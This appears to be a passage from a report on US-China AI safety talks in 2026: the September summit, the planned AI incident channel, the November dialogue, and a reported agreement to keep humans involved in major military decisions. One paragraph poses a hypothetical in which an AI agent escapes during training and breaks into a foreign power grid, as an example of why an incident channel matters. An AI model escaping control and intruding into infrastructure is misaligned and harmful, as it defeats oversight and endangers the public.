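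Chinese scientists and officials disagreed about restraint. Zhu Songchun, the head of a state-backed AGI programme, and Yin Hejun, the science minister, opposed it. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who led the state's expert committee on AI governance, warned that reckless development could threaten humanity. Xi Jinping had sent Yao a letter of praise that June. Brakel thought the cautious side was winning "for now", and wanted Western governments to strengthen it by keeping China in technical meetings on safety.

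Official talks had not started well. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

### The September 2026 summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh.

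The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the title doesn't mean the talks are what the institute wanted. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term, though the Chinese text still refers to AI. The two versions also differ slightly on timing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Americans as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a first session had already taken place during trade talks shortly before the summit.

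The published agreement does not limit what either country may build or set common safety standards. It also gives neither side a way to check what the other is doing, which any agreement to limit AGI would need. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

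The channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during training and breaks into a Chinese electricity company's computers. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. The channel would not stop the agent from escaping, but a prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation, and possibly a war, if Beijing believed it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

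The institute's statement of 24 September, during Xi's visit, was about the United Nations, not the summit. Trump and Xi agreed at the summit to tell each other about accidents, which fell far short of what the institute wants. Four days after the statement, Brakel called for a limit on recursive self-improvement, work that might cause the worst accidents.

### Whether the dialogue met as planned

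Chinese negotiators seemed ready to discuss details. One person involved told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that the two countries planned to make progress on specific problems in November. The account's post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested that they begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to do so. The post also called for more countries to have a say.

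On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is close to Tegmark's idea of regulators comparing notes, but the United States still has no binding national standards to compare.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Such an agreement would be broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden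 in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, and would keep military planning systems closer to being tools. But Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement, and Bessent did not define "major".

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place by the end of November, as neither government appears to have announced a separate session. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as due that month. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the session. Abiri suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is the kind of standard Tegmark wants.

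The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump, while in Shenzhen, repeated his opposition to global regulation. Tegmark's plan for the two powers to set standards and press everyone else to follow therefore conflicts with Trump's opposition to global rules and, at least officially, with China's preference for working through the UN.

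The United States is also still trying to stay ahead. When Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview, he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and defended tighter limits on chips. This combination of talks and competition is closer to Amodei's approach, in which democracies keep their lead while seeking global coordination, than to the institute's. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They might settle how the incident channel will work, but there is no sign that either will propose a limit on AGI.
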